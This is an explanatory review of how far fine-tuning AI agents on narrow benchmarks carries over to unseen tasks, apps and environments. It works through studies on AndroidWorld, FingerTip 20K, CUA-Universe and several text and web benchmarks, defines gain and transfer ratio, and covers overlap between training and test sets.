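# Does Fine-Tuning on a Narrow Agent Benchmark Transfer to Unseen Scenarios?

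## What fine-tuning an agent changes, and what counts as an unseen scenario

An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in an environment such as a phone, a website or a simulated room. Many current agents run on multimodal models, which take both text and images, such as screenshots. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are collections of tasks, each with a way to decide whether the agent succeeded. An agent's success rate is the share of attempts in which it completed the task.

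One way to raise that rate is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model (the base model) further on tasks from the benchmark or tasks much like them. A small fine-tuned model often matches or beats a far larger general-purpose model on that benchmark. But a model that completes 70% of the tasks in a phone benchmark may have learned to operate phones in general, or only the twenty apps in the benchmark. Either way, the score would be the same, but the results on someone's actual phone would be very different.

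### One task on a phone

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps, which run on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Most of the tasks are templates with blanks, such as "Create a new contact for {name}. Their number is {number}." Filling the blanks, for example with Ana Ruiz and 555-0142, gives a task instance.

Before the attempt, the benchmark software resets the phone to a known state, including the clock, which always starts at 15:34 on October 15, 2023. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the instruction, the current screenshot, and a history of its earlier screenshots, thoughts and actions at each step. It returns a short written thought and one of nine types of action, such as tapping at given coordinates, typing,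 scrolling, or opening an app by name. The first action might be to open Contacts. The emulator carries it out and returns a new screenshot, which shows a list of contacts with a plus button. The model taps the button and gets a blank form. It then taps the name field, types the name, taps the phone field, types the number, taps "Save", and declares the task finished. The full record of observations and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory. This one has eight actions, and the limit for the task is twelve, set at roughly twice the number people needed.

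To check success, a script searches the phone's contacts database for the new entry and scores the attempt 1 if the entry is there and 0 if it isn't, regardless of the steps the agent took. Such checks are much more reliable than asking another model to judge the attempt, but *MAPLE* (2026) points out that a rigid script can occasionally fail an agent that reached the goal by a valid alternative route.

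### What the two kinds of training do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate recorded actions. To record such actions for *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) had 20 annotators operate physical Android phones through a web page over a year. The page logged every action and the resulting screenshot, and the annotators typed a short description of each action before taking it. The resulting dataset, AndroidControl, contains 15,283 demonstrations across 833 apps.

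Each step in a demonstration of the contact task becomes one training example. The model receives the instruction $q$ and the situation $s_t$ (the screen plus the history), and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the annotator's action $a_t$, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, q)$. For example, "tap the phone field" becomes slightly more likely when the form is blank. Training doesn't check whether the contact was saved. The training data also contains only screens that the annotators visited, and Li and colleagues told their annotators to avoid unnecessary actions. A model that taps the wrong field lands on a screen unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Gu and colleagues give this accumulation of errors as a reason to train in a live environment instead.

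In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Gu and colleagues start from a model that has already had SFT on phone and computer trajectories and have it attempt each task instance eight times, with some randomness in its choices. Suppose two of the eight attempts leave Ana Ruiz in the database and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean reward is $\mu = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma \approx 0.43$. Each trajectory gets the weight $(R - \mu)/\sigma$, where $R$ is its own reward: about +1.73 for the two successes and −0.58 for the six failures. Training then makes every action in the successful trajectories more likely and every action in the failed ones less likely. This is crude, because a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the tap on "Save". If all eight attempts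 fail, every reward equals the mean and the comparison provides no training signal, which is one reason to start with a model that can already do some of the tasks.

Neither training signal distinguishes understanding the form from memorizing it. If the plus button is always in the same corner of the same app, a model that learned to tap that corner earns the same credit as one that learned to look for a plus button.

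### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that fine-tuning teaches a general skill, such as finding the control for adding an item, matching each piece of information to its labeled field, and saving. The improvement should then survive a change of app or layout, because the skill doesn't depend on either. The other hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly teaches the agent to reproduce patterns from the training data, such as a particular icon at particular coordinates leading to a particular screen. In that case, the improvement should shrink as the test moves away from the training data, and disappear once those patterns no longer work. Both hypotheses predict improvement on familiar tests, so only unfamiliar ones can distinguish them. Those tests must also break the learned patterns, so a second contacts app with its plus button in the same corner would provide little evidence either way.

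Most real cases fall between the two, because operating an app takes several abilities, and they need not travel equally far. Li and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model in two ways. When it received only the overall goal, it chose the right action in 70.8% of steps on tests like the training data and 58.5% on apps absent from training. When it also received an instruction for each step ("set the hours to 6"), the figures were 83.2% and 78.5%. So finding a named control carried over to new apps rather well, and working out which control comes next carried over less well. (This model read text descriptions of the screen instead of screenshots.)

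Gu and colleagues looked at tasks that their model failed before RL and completed afterwards, even though the tasks' templates were absent from training. One task was to delete several named recipes. After RL, the model used the app's search function to find them. The training set had contained a related task, deleting the recipes that use a given ingredient, where search is also the quick method. The model seems to have learned a skill, but a narrow one, since both tasks use the same search box in the same recipe app. The researchers inferred the link between the two tasks from reading the trajectories and did not test it by removing the related task from training.

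Some gains transfer widely but are weak evidence of whether the model has become better at navigation. Gu and colleagues' prompt included an added action for returning an answer to the user, and before RL the model completed none of the tasks in which the user asks for information. Learning to use that action would help in any app.

### Degrees of novelty

"Unseen" covers a wide range, and studies differ in which part of it they test.

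The mildest case is a new instance of the same task, such as the contact task with another name and number. This is usually easy, but not always. In one AndroidWorld template, the agent has to record an expense under a given category, and the category buttons scroll sideways. Rawles and colleagues found that their agent, built on a large model without fine-tuning, could complete the task when the category was "Housing" or "Social", which were visible without scrolling, but consistently failed when it was "Food" or "Other", which were off the screen. Changing one word in the instruction changed which actions the task required. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that AndroidWorld varies the values in the instruction but does not systematically vary the interface theme or the data already in the app.

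A new template sets a different task in an app whose screens are already familiar to the agent. For example, AndroidWorld has a second contacts template in which the agent must fill in the form but *not* save it. An agent that replays the sequence from the first template will get nearly every step right but fail the task because it saves the contact.

The goal can stay the same in a new app while nearly everything else changes. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) count setting an alarm for 6:00 PM as one task across all clock apps, provided that the goal, the starting state and the condition for success are the same. The layout, order of actions, wording, permissions and data storage may all differ. They argue that a high score in a single app can mean that the agent understands the task or only that it knows that app.

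The unseen scenario furthest from training is a new environment with different observations and actions. A phone agent that reads screenshots and taps at coordinates might have to pick elements out of a web page's code or move around a simulated room. Some of what it learned, such as the gesture for going back, may then have no counterpart.

Existing datasets separate some of these cases. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,350 tasks on 137 websites and has three test sets: new tasks on websites from the training data, websites absent from training, and whole domains absent from training (Information and Service). AndroidControl (2024) has test sets for unseen tasks, unseen apps and unseen app categories, though these overlap because an app from an unseen category is also an unseen app.

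In the Mind2Web results, a greater degree of novelty did not always make tasks harder. The best model got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks, 38.9% on new websites and 39.6% on new domains. Accuracy fell 13 points when the website was unfamiliar, but no further when the subject was unfamiliar too. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes more from differences in how websites are designed and used than from what they are about. Test tasks can also be less novel than their label suggests. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that Mind2Web's new-task test set overlaps substantially with its training tasks. It measures the similarity between every pair of tasks on the same website and rebuilds the test set from the least similar ones.

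### The formal version

The standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning is as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward. Gu and colleagues use this description for AndroidWorld-Generalization, their version of the phone benchmark with separate training and test tasks. The state is the screenshot plus the history, the actions are taps and similar inputs, the rule is how Android responds, and the reward is 0 until the last step, where it is 0 or 1.

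A *contextual* Markov decision process adds a context $c$, such as a task instance, a template or an app, that stays fixed throughout each attempt. Researchers split the possible contexts into two disjoint sets, $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$, train the agent on the first, and measure its expected final reward on the second without further training.

Having no member in common is a weak requirement. Contacts for Ana Ruiz and Ana Ruis are different contexts if $c$ is the instance, and the same context if $c$ is the template. Researchers who use the formalism must state what they varied, but it does not measure how far apart the two sets are. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also note that the context can determine everything about the process except the set of actions, which they assume is fixed. A new environment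 with new actions therefore falls outside the definition unless someone first defines one set of actions that covers both environments.

### Gain, transfer ratio and drop

A hypothetical model is fine-tuned on some phone apps, then tested on held-out tasks in those apps and on apps it has never seen.

| | Familiar apps | Unseen apps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 15% |
| Fine-tuned model | 70% | 45% |
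| Gain | 50 points | 30 points |

The gain is the fine-tuned model's success rate minus its base model's on the same test. The transfer ratio is the gain on unseen tests divided by the gain on familiar tests, which are those like the training data. A gain of 30 points on unseen tests and 50 points on familiar ones gives a transfer ratio of 0.6. The drop is one model's success rate on familiar tests minus its rate on unseen ones. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on familiar tests and 45% of the time on unseen ones has a drop of 25 points.

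A drop of 25 points sounds like a failure to generalize. Yet the model now completes three times as many tasks in unseen apps as it did before. The base model's drop was only 5 points, and it was the worse model everywhere. The three quantities are linked:

$$\text{drop after} = \text{drop before} + (\text{gain on familiar} - \text{gain on unseen})$$

or 25 = 5 + (50 − 30). The first term on the right has nothing to do with fine-tuning. It may only mean that the unseen apps are harder. A drop on its own mixes the two terms, and separating them takes the base model's score on both tests. Kirk and colleagues make a related complaint about the "generalisation gap", which is nearly the same quantity as the drop but uses the training contexts themselves as the familiar side. An agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero. They recommend the gap only as a supplement to performance on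 the test.

The skill hypothesis predicts a transfer ratio near 1 at every degree of novelty, and the pattern hypothesis predicts a ratio that falls toward 0 as novelty increases. But the ratio becomes erratic when the gain on familiar tests is small, and it depends on the unit of measurement.

AndroidControl illustrates both points. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 5 to 13,604. With 5, the model chose the right action in 26.9% of steps on familiar tests and 25.7% on unseen apps, a gap of 1.2 points. With all 13,604, it reached 70.8% and 58.5%, a gap of 12.3 points. The gap grew tenfold while accuracy on unseen apps more than doubled. If the 5-demonstration model stands in for the base model, the transfer ratio is 32.8/43.9, or about 0.75.

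Those figures measure single steps, but users care about whole tasks. Li and colleagues assume for simplicity that steps succeed or fail independently, so the probability of completing a five-step task is the step accuracy raised to the fifth power. On that assumption, the model with all the demonstrations would complete about 18% of five-step tasks in familiar apps and 7% in unseen ones, while the model with 5 demonstrations would complete almost none. The transfer ratio for whole tasks is then about 0.38.

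## Tests on held-out tasks and apps from the training benchmark

Researchers can check whether fine-tuning transfers by training an agent on part of a benchmark and testing it on the rest. Until recently, those who trained phone agents with RL rarely did this. AndroidWorld had no training set, and Gu and colleagues note that earlier researchers either trained and tested on the same tasks or generated their own training tasks without checking for overlap with the test tasks.

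### Three ways to divide AndroidWorld

AndroidWorld-Generalization divides the AndroidWorld tasks in three ways. Gu and colleagues trained a separate model for each division, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model each time.

The test on new instances used the same templates for training and testing but filled in the blanks differently. Of the 116 templates, 38 produce the same task whatever the random seed, which left 78 for this test. The test on new templates split each app's templates about three to one between training and testing, so the agent faced new tasks in familiar apps. The test on new apps used 12 apps for training and five others for testing. Training and test tasks were also matched for average difficulty, which is about 1.7 throughout on a scale from 1 to 3.

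| Test | Training instances | Test instances | Gain after 500 training steps | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | 1,149 | 234 | 21.8 points | 1 (reference) |
| New templates | 836 | 54 | 15.7 points | 0.72 |
| New apps | 905 | 48 | 8.3 points | 0.38 |

On new templates and new apps, success levelled off early, while success on the training tasks kept rising. Longer training would probably have widened the gap.

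The order of the three gains is more trustworthy than the ratios, because each gain belongs to a different model with a different training set, and the tests differ too. Gu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with PPO, another RL algorithm, which weights each piece of the model's output separately instead of giving the whole attempt one weight. The gains were 17.1 points on the familiar test and 15.7 and 8.3 points on the unfamiliar ones, for ratios of 0.92 and 0.49. The gains on the unfamiliar tests were the same as before, so the ratios rose only because the model improved less on the familiar test.

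The new-app test is also weighted toward one app. Eight of its 16 templates come from Broccoli, a recipe app, and the other eight from a to-do list, a map, a clock and an audio recorder. The test has 48 instances, so an 8.3-point gain is only four more completed tasks, which leaves considerable statistical uncertainty.

### Why the 26.1 in the abstract is not comparable

The paper's abstract lists the three gains as 26.1, 15.7 and 8.3 points, but the first figure comes from a different experiment. In that experiment, the model trained for 2,000 steps instead of 500, on a curriculum that started with easy tasks and added harder ones later. It was tested on all 116 templates so that the result could be compared with published AndroidWorld scores, and its success rate rose from 23.0% to 49.1%.

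Dividing by 26.1 would give ratios of 0.60 and 0.32, which overstate the loss because the familiar side of the comparison had four times as much training. It also blurs the meaning of "unseen instance". The 38 templates that cannot vary were absent from the training set but present in this test, so about a third of the test templates were new to the model. *CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, makes this mistake in its introduction, where it compares 26.1 with 8.3.

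### Which skills carried over

Gu and colleagues found five new templates that the model failed before RL and completed afterwards, and traced each to a training template that could have taught the necessary skill. One is the recipe search described earlier. Another barely differs from its training template, since the model trained on adding a *favorite* location marker to a map and was tested on adding a location marker.

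A more interesting pair of tasks involves two different apps. In training, the model filled in a contact form without saving it, and in the test it had to record an expense with a name, an amount and a category. The researchers explain the result by saying that the model had learned to put each piece of information in the right field. The first hypothesis predicts this general skill, but the evidence is weak. Every app in this test also had templates in the training set, so the model may have learned the expense form from other expense tasks.

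The remaining two templates are questions, such as what is on the calendar for Friday at 10:00, so some of the 15.7 points probably came from learning to use the added answer action.

### Brief training in the new apps

A little training on the new apps improved results more than all the earlier training on other apps. Gu and colleagues took the model that had trained for 500 steps on the 12 familiar apps and trained it for 50 more steps on eight task instances from each of the five new apps. Scores on the 48 test instances rose by 10.4 points when they trained a separate copy of the model for each app, and by 6.3 points when they trained one model on all five.

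Guo and colleagues report that the success rate for the separate copies rose from 27.1% after training in other apps to 37.5% after practice in the new ones. These rates correspond to 13 and 18 of 48 tasks, compared with about 9 before any RL.

But the practice instances came from the same 16 templates as the test. The clock app has only one template in the set, so the model practiced eight versions of the task it was then tested on. This again tests new instances of familiar templates, in an app that was new to the model 50 steps earlier.

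Guo and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 12 apps, let it practice some templates in 13 new apps, and tested it on other templates in those new apps. Practice raised success from 38.6% to 40.0%. In new apps whose Google Play category had no match among the training apps, success fell from 29.4% to 25.5%.

The 1.4-point gain may overstate the benefit of practice, because the practicing agent seems to have kept written notes about procedures from the training apps, and those notes alone brought success to 43.3%. Notes that a second model wrote from the agent's attempts in the new apps brought success to 48.1% without changing the agent's parameters, and combining such notes with training brought it to 52.9%. The base model and training procedure differ from those of Gu and colleagues, so the 1.4-point and 10.4-point gains are not a controlled comparison. Still, the difference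 suggests that most of the 10.4 points came from practicing the test templates rather than from learning the apps.

### Unseen users, apps and requests in FingerTip 20K

The losses look milder in a dataset with many more apps. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 21,437 demonstrations in 506 apps, recorded by 95 people in mainland China as they used their own phones for a month. The benchmark has two kinds of task. In task suggestion, the model receives the user's profile, the time, the type of location and up to 20 of the user's earlier requests, and must predict what the user wants to do now, including the app. A language model judges whether the prediction matches. In task execution, the agent carries out a request on a physical phone, and people check the result.

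The researchers removed all the training data from three users, seven apps and four categories of request, then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on the remaining 14,706 demonstrations.

| Test set | Task suggestion | Task execution |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 19.9% | 13.5% |
| Unseen users (126 episodes) | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| Unseen apps (106 episodes) | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Unseen request categories (99 episodes) | 15.2% | 13.1% |

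The model lost about a quarter of its success rate on suggestion in each case, but almost nothing on execution. Yang and colleagues drew the three subsets from the original test set, so the 19.9% average includes some unfamiliar cases, and the true drop is probably a little larger.

These are drops rather than gains because Yang and colleagues tested the base model only on the original test set, where it scored 3.1% on suggestion and 1.5% on execution. If it had scored the same in the unseen apps, the transfer ratios there would be 0.66 for suggestion and 0.93 for execution, far above the 0.38 on AndroidWorld.

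The input may explain much of this. In task execution, the agent receives the complete sequence of actions that the same user performed in a similar earlier task, so it has less need to have seen the app in training. In task suggestion, the list of earlier requests probably helps in a similar way, since it can reveal which apps the person uses. When Yang and colleagues removed that list from the input to GPT-4.1, a large general-purpose model, leaving three screenshots, its success rate fell from 9.9% to 4.3%.

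Changing the task hurt performance much more than changing the app. A model fine-tuned on suggestion scored 1.0% on execution, and one fine-tuned on execution scored 2.9% on suggestion, both slightly below the base model. The phones, users and apps were the same. Suggestion requires a sentence as output and execution requires a series of actions, but evidently neither model had learned anything about phones that helped with the other task.

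### Training only on programs absent from the test

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Universe*, report base scores, which the FingerTip experiment lacks. They tested on 244 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs. The agent can work through the screen or through text commands. They fine-tuned two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model on successful trajectories from a larger model, Kimi K2.5. They trained one version only on eight programs absent from the test, such as Blender (3D modelling) and Zotero (reference management), and the other on those eight plus the eight test programs.

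| Test program | Base model | Gain from training on 8 other programs | Gain from training on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbird | 33.3% | +13.4 points | +40.0 points |
| VS Code | 26.1% | +8.7 | +17.4 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 34.8% | +4.3 | +17.4 |
| GIMP | 26.9% | +3.9 | +15.4 |
| Chrome | 23.9% | +2.2 | +13.1 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 8.5% | +2.1 | +10.3 |
| VLC | 29.4% | +2.0 | +8.0 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 27.7% | −1.9 | +4.1 |
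| All | 24.2% | +3.2 | +16.0 |

Training on other programs raised overall success to 27.4%, a gain of 3.2 points, and training on all 16 raised it to 40.2%, a gain of 16.0 points. (The paper's text gives the second gain as 13.2, which does not match its table.) The transfer ratio is 0.20. Of the 244 tasks, the model completed about 8 more without training on the test programs and about 39 more after training on them.

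Scores rose in seven of the eight programs, with no training data from those programs, and fell only in Impress. The gain was 13.4 points in the email program Thunderbird, 8.7 in the code editor VS Code, and between 2.0 and 4.3 in the other five. The two largest gains look smaller when counted in tasks. Thunderbird has only 15 tasks, of which the three models completed 5, 7 and 11, so its 13.4-point gain is the two-task difference between the first two models.

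This model mostly learned how to use commands. When Shi and colleagues restricted the version trained on all 16 programs to the screen, it completed 23.4% of the tasks, against 21.7% for the base model. Many of the commands belong to a single program, so it is not surprising that training in Blender did little to improve performance on spreadsheet tasks. The version trained on all 16 programs did better when the programs were familiar but the tools were different. On OSWorld-MCP, which offers 158 tools in a format absent from its training, it scored 28.7%, against 20.9% for the base model.

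The version trained on all 16 programs also had more training data, so the 16.0-point difference reflects both familiarity with the programs and the amount of data. *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held the amount fixed by fine-tuning each phone agent on 2,000 trajectories, and varied only how many apps the trajectories came from. Going from 15 apps to 53 raised success in unseen AndroidWorld apps from 60.7% to 67.5%. Success in the original 15 apps fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%, although their share of the training data dropped from 100% to 39%.

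This is good evidence that variety in training helps with unseen apps, though part of the benefit may come from training on apps similar to the test apps. Yan and colleagues' collection of Android apps contains five file managers and two calendars, so a wider selection is more likely to include an app that closely resembles any given test app.

### Checking for overlap between training and test tasks

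All of these comparisons assume that the training set does not contain the test tasks. Gu and colleagues checked this by hand, which is possible with a fixed list of templates but impractical when a model writes thousands of training tasks. Yan and colleagues reused a method from their earlier project, *OpenMobile* (2026), in which software explores each app and records its screens, and a model then writes instructions for tasks that can be done in the app. Since a recipe app does only a few things, some of the generated tasks are bound to resemble the benchmark's.

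OpenMobile-2's smaller model rose from 54.3% to 74.0% on AndroidWorld, but the training environment includes AndroidWorld's apps. The improvement is therefore at best evidence of transfer to new tasks in familiar apps.

Yan and colleagues checked the overlap with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers (3,072 of them here), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $u_g$ is the embedding of training instruction $g$ and $v_t$ that of test instruction $t$, both scaled to length 1, their cosine similarity is $u_g \cdot v_t$, which equals 1 for identical texts. The researchers gave each training instruction the score of its nearest test instruction:

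$$m(g) = \max_t \; u_g \cdot v_t$$

Of 7,718 training instructions, 86 (1.11%) scored above 0.7 for similarity to AndroidWorld's test instructions. The highest score was 0.892, and there were no exact matches. The RL tasks were compared only with the paper's own benchmark, MobileGym++ Bench, and 6.1% of the instructions scored above 0.7.

The 1.11% is a share of the training tasks, so it could understate how much of the test overlaps with them. AndroidWorld has only 116 test tasks. The 86 instructions could each resemble a different test task, which would give three quarters of the test a close match in the training data, or they could all resemble the same one, which would make the effect negligible. The published figures don't distinguish these cases, but counting the test tasks that have a close match in training would.

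Comparing instructions also leaves out the screens and the actions. The two recipe-deletion tasks lead to the same search box, no matter how far apart their embeddings are. Tasks with nearly identical instructions can also end in opposite ways, as when one asks the agent to save a contact and the other asks it to leave the contact unsaved.

Work on text models gives some idea of how much overlap between training and test data filters can miss. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for "semantic duplicates", which are training items worded differently from a test item but close enough in substance that learning to solve one suffices to solve the other. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found. Checking only the nearest match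 by embedding also missed many. In one programming benchmark, the nearest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of the problems, but 75.9% had a duplicate among the top 100 matches from each training dataset.

### What held-out tasks still share with the training

Even with a clean split, training and test tasks have much in common. In AndroidWorld-Generalization, the same people wrote both sets of tasks, the agent has the same nine actions in both, and the same kind of script checks whether it succeeded. A model can learn the conventions of such a benchmark, such as when to declare a task finished, and apply them in a held-out app without being any better at using phones elsewhere.

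A side experiment by Gu and colleagues suggests how much the success check matters. They trained the same model twice on easy tasks, once with the scripts providing the reward and once with Gemini 2.5 Pro judging the screenshots, and used the scripts to test both versions. Success rose by 26.2 points with the scripts' rewards and 11.5 with Gemini's. Gemini had passed many failed attempts, and the gap between its success rate and the scripts' grew from about 10 points to about 20 during training. If Gemini had also scored the test, much of this error would have gone unnoticed. The scripts are far more accurate, but when they are wrong in training, a test that uses them repeats the error.

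Spiesberger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the held-out half. It did not change on a related benchmark, but the model scored close to chance there, so the comparison is weak. They use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to held-out items from the same benchmark but not beyond it.

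The CUA-Universe test has less in common with its training than the AndroidWorld splits do. Other people wrote its test tasks, which come from OSWorld, and OSWorld's own checks scored them, whereas a model judged the training trajectories. It also has the lowest transfer ratio, 0.20, but it differs from the AndroidWorld study in too many other ways to say why. Its gain of 3.2 points and the 8.3-point gain on AndroidWorld are evidence against the strictest form of the pattern hypothesis, under which nothing should carry over to a new app. But both gains are much smaller than a skill that works in any app would produce, and Tran and colleagues likewise found that success in one app did not reliably extend to others with the same goal. Shared tasks, actions and checks can only help the model, so gains measured within one benchmark are best read as an upper estimate of what would carry over outside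 it.

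## Tests in environments the training never used

Two studies from the spring of 2026 found nearly opposite results outside the training benchmark. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues trained models in one text environment and found that very little of the improvement carried over to four others (a transfer ratio below 0.1). In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy trained a model on six websites and found that it improved nearly as much, on average, on four other benchmarks (a transfer ratio of about 0.9).

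### Training in one of five text environments

Xi and colleagues used two text-only models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In WebShop the agent buys products from a simulated online store, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid of rooms. Each environment has its own commands. For example, WebShop accepts "search" and "click", while TextCraft accepts "get", "craft" and "inventory".

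The researchers trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, using the same form of RL as Gu and colleagues with eight attempts per task, and then tested every copy in all five. These are the results for the 7B model, with the training environment in bold:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Base model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
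| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, so these are average scores rather than strict success rates. The average gain is 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, so the transfer ratio is 0.08. For the 3B model, the gains are 50.7 and 3.3 points, for a ratio of 0.07.

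The models learned more than the particular tasks they trained on. When the 7B model trained only on the easier half of WebShop's tasks, its score on the harder half rose from 17.4 to 77.5. But the improvement mostly did not carry over to other environments.

The small averages also hide large changes in both directions. Across the two models, 28 of the 40 scores in unseen environments rose and 12 fell. The effect depended heavily on the test environment. Training in other environments raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by 10.6 points on average but slightly lowered its SearchQA and ALFWorld scores. Xi and colleagues attribute this to strict rules about valid commands and sparse feedback. For example, ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens." But their summary of the environments lists the same properties for TextCraft as for ALFWorld, and TextCraft scores rose by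 4.2 points on average.

### One large gain and one large loss

The largest gain in an unseen environment came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop, where the 7B model improved by 18.5 points and the 3B model by 7.7. Xi and colleagues compared two attempts at the same shopping task. The base model pasted the entire instruction into the search bar, got a page of irrelevant products and chose one from the wrong category. The model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product. Picking out what to search for looks like a general skill, but transfer was weaker in the other direction. Training on WebShop raised the 7B model's SearchQA score by only 2.1 points.

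The largest loss was also on WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions for the agent at each step. Xi and colleagues conclude from the trajectories that the model came to depend on this list and could no longer plan properly without it.

Two results fit badly with this explanation. TextCraft, ALFWorld and SearchQA don't supply a list either, yet the same model's scores there changed by +5.6, +1.6 and −1.8 points. The 3B model, which trained with the same list, nearly doubled its WebShop score, from 15.3 to 28.4. The 7B model's loss is probably not due to chance, because adding BabyAI training after TextCraft also cut its WebShop score, from 38.3 to 23.0. The cause remains unclear, but retraining in BabyAI without the list would test this explanation directly.

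Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in nearly all others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model with RL in WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) or SciWorld (a simulated laboratory), and tested it in the others. Of 18 success rates in unseen environments, 16 fell.

Part of this decline is forgetting. The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues first gave it some training in environments that they later used as tests. One starting model had brief RL training in WebShop, and its success rate there fell from 34.4% to 15.0% after training on Sokoban. The same starting model had no such preparation in ALFWorld, but its success rate there still fell from 25.8% to 10.8% after further training in WebShop.

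### Training on six websites

Lù and Reddy's method, Agent-as-Annotators, uses a large model in place of the people who usually create training data. A language model first invented 250 users, such as a data scientist who likes hiking. Gemini 3 Pro, a large general-purpose model from Google, then explored each of six websites in the role of each user and wrote tasks, along with hints about what success would look like. Next, it attempted the tasks without seeing the hints, then used the hints to judge its own attempts. It passed 2,322 of roughly 3,000 attempts.

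The six websites come from WebArena, a benchmark with its own copies of a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, the shop's administration pages, an encyclopedia and a map. Lù and Reddy used SFT to train Qwen3.5-9B, a multimodal model with 9 billion parameters, on the successful trajectories, including Gemini's written reasoning. They trained the family's 4B and 2B models the same way.

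The evaluation used WebArena's own test tasks, which people wrote, and four other benchmarks. VisualWebArena has web tasks that depend on images. WorkArena L1 has basic tasks in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use for internal requests and records, and WorkArena++ L2 has longer tasks on the same platform. MiniWoB has tiny artificial web pages that test single skills, such as entering a time.

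| Benchmark | 9B | 4B | 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (training sites) | 31.0 → 41.5% (+10.5) | 24.1 → 35.2% (+11.1) | 3.1 → 9.2% (+6.1) |
| VisualWebArena | 28.5 → 33.9% (+5.4) | 24.7 → 30.1% (+5.4) | 5.3 → 7.6% (+2.3) |
| WorkArena L1 | 33.3 → 51.5% (+18.2) | 33.6 → 44.8% (+11.2) | 4.2 → 6.7% (+2.5) |
| WorkArena++ L2 | 2.2 → 9.7% (+7.5) | 1.6 → 3.8% (+2.2) | 0 → 0% (0) |
| MiniWoB | 63.2 → 69.0% (+5.8) | 61.1 → 66.9% (+5.8) | 11.8 → 38.6% (+26.8) |

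The 9B model gained 10.5 points on WebArena and an average of 9.2 points on the other four benchmarks, a transfer ratio of 0.88. The WebArena gain brought it level with the untrained Qwen3.5-27B. The transfer ratio is 0.55 for the 4B model and 1.29 for the 2B model, but the 2B model's ratio falls to 0.26 without MiniWoB.

### How unfamiliar the other benchmarks were

VisualWebArena reuses two of WebArena's sites, Shopping and Reddit, and only its third site, Classifieds, is new (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024). The fine-tuned models had therefore trained on two of its three sites, though not on tasks that depend on images. Lù and Reddy describe all four of the other benchmarks as "fully out-of-distribution", which is wrong for VisualWebArena, but a summary in their appendix more accurately labels it as having different tasks and the other three as having different environments.

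The results by site don't settle whether familiarity with the sites explains the gain. If it did, Classifieds should have improved least. The 4B model fits that pattern, losing 1.7 points on Classifieds while gaining 10.1 on Reddit and 7.0 on Shopping. The 9B model does not, as it gained 13.4 points on Classifieds, 14.1 on Reddit and 2.6 on Shopping. The 9B figures are also unreliable, because the overall success rate published with them, 33.7%, is lower than the rate on each of the three sites. At least one of the numbers must be wrong or come from a different set of tasks. Leaving out VisualWebArena raises the 9B model's transfer ratio to 1.0 and barely changes the 4B model's, so the high ratio does not depend on that benchmark.

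ServiceNow is a better test because its layout, forms and menus differ from those of the training sites. The gain there was uneven. Of the 60 additional WorkArena L1 tasks that the 9B model completed, 35 were orders from a catalog, where its success rate rose from 57.8% to 96.7%. Choosing a product, setting its options and placing an order is close to what the model had practiced in WebArena's shop. Its success rate on list-filtering tasks stayed at 1.7%.

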